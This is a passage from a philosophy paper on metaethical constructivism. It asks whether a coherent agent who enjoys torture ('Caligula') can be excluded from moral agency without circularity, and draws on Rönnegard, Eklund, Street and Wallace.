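The grounds for exclusion that pass the tests fail to exclude at least some coherent Caligulas. A ground might require an ability that can be described without mentioning attitudes to torture, such as foresight, sympathy with friends or a sense of obligation to keep promises. If any such ability commits a coherent agent to the requirement not to torture, Caligula is impossible, as Kantian constructivists say. Otherwise, there could be a coherent Caligula who has the ability and still enjoys torture. Humean constructivists like Hopster accept that coherent agents can differ in their attitudes to torture, so they are unlikely to find an ability that every coherent Caligula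 lacks.

### Moral agency as a status people confer

A defender of the exclusion can reply that the second test is too strict. Moral agency might be more like legal adulthood than like being a mammal. Legislators chose 18 as the age of adulthood, rather than discovering it, because they had to decide who could vote and sign contracts, and their values influenced the choice. If moral agency is also a status that people confer for practical purposes, a standard for it can contain moral values without being flawed.

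Rönnegard (2015), in *Necessary Conditions for Moral Agency*, takes a view of this kind while discussing whether corporations are moral agents. He holds that the requirements for moral agency are "normatively decided by us", given our understanding of the abilities involved. But he thinks a particular attribution of responsibility is a description. Once people have settled what a moral agent is, saying that one is responsible for polluting a river describes what it has done.

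The strongest defence of excluding Caligula starts from people's need to know whom they can live with under shared rules. Someone who will never accept the rule against torture is a poor candidate for such a life. People could therefore confer moral agency only on those who can accept certain basic rules, which they would list openly. Their purpose would be to organise their lives together, not to save constructivism. The standard would also exclude Marta, who sees nothing wrong with torturing burglars, and its defenders could accept that.

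But the exclusion may not serve these purposes. Caligula understands rules, and he can make agreements and keep them when it suits him. People who want to protect themselves may find it more useful to keep making demands of him and holding him to his word than to exclude him. His victims may also want to call him to account, whether or not he listens. Legislators face a similar problem, and they do not usually exempt violent adults from the criminal law for rejecting it.

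Even if the exclusion is good policy, it cannot give moral judgements the objectivity that Hopster wants for them. Suppose a tennis club expels every member who doubts the treasurer's honesty, and is right to expel them because they had also been breaking windows. The remaining members then vote unanimously that the treasurer is honest. Their vote is no better evidence of his honesty than the divided vote would have been. Similarly, if people confer moral agency only on those who can accept the rule against torture, it is no surprise that every moral agent supports the rule.

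### Why our concept?

In *Reply to Critics*, Eklund raises a problem that also applies here. He imagines another community, the Others, whose word "right" guides their actions just as ours guides ours, but applies to different acts. We may say that our concept is the right one to use, but the Others can say the same about theirs, in their sense of "right". Stating the question in purely descriptive terms does not help, because a description of the two concepts leaves open which of them to act on. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he takes from Tristram McPherson.

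Eklund discusses concepts such as right, good and reason, but one can ask the same question about moral agency. Suppose Caligula's courtiers call someone a "moral agent" only if he feels no pity. They use the term as we do, to decide whose opinions count and whom to hold to the rules. By their standard, nurses and most parents are not moral agents, and every moral agent approves of torture. If we object that they should not disqualify people for feeling pity, they can reply that we should not disqualify people for being cruel.

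One response is to rule out rival concepts altogether. Perhaps a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to, so two communities whose words have the same role must be talking about the same thing. The courtiers would then mean what we mean by "moral agent", and at least one side would be wrong about who is one. Eklund takes this proposal seriously but admits it might not be enough. A concept could lack rivals without deserving any authority, just as the only performance of a song is trivially the best so far but may still be bad.

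Eklund's main target is the realist who thinks that reality itself favours certain ways of acting, so his problem does not show that realists have an advantage over Humean constructivists. Humeans may even find it less troubling. Eklund mentions philosophers who are happy to say that we simply pick one of the rival concepts. Street could say that we use our concept because of what we value, and that nothing further makes it the correct one.

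This is harder for Hopster to say because he wants the requirement not to torture to have more authority than our own values give it. If he excludes Caligula using a concept that rests on those values, the requirement gains no authority. He would need a reason to prefer our concept of a moral agent to the courtiers', and that reason could not be that ours rules out torture.

### Can antirealists use a moral standard?

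Antirealists can still use moral ideas to define moral agency. Wallace, for example, appeals to fairness to decide who is responsible, and an antirealist who values fairness can do the same. People have to rely on some of their values when they assess others, and doing so is not circular in itself.

An antirealist argues in a circle when she also uses her standard for moral agency to show that morality is objective. Suppose she says that only people who value fairness are moral agents. She then concludes that it is fully objective that fairness matters, because this judgement follows from every moral agent's standpoint. But it does so only because she excluded everyone who doesn't value fairness. Caligula's courtiers could use the same method to show that pity is objectively a weakness, by counting only people who think so as moral agents.

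A theorist can avoid circularity by choosing a moral standard for agency that people can meet without accepting it. Suppose she counts people as moral agents only if they can understand demands, because she thinks it unfair to blame anyone who cannot. This standard rests on a moral judgement, but someone can understand demands without caring about fairness. So it remains an open question whether all moral agents have reason to be fair. An ideally coherent Caligula would be a counterexample, because he understands the demand not to torture but his standpoint gives him no reason to comply.

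The antirealist can also keep a standard that excludes Caligula, provided she uses it only to decide how to treat people. Based on her own values, she may refuse to argue with him, stop expecting apologies from him and keep him locked up. His courtiers can use their standard in the same way to decide how to treat her. If they are as coherent as he is, a Humean cannot say they are mistaken.
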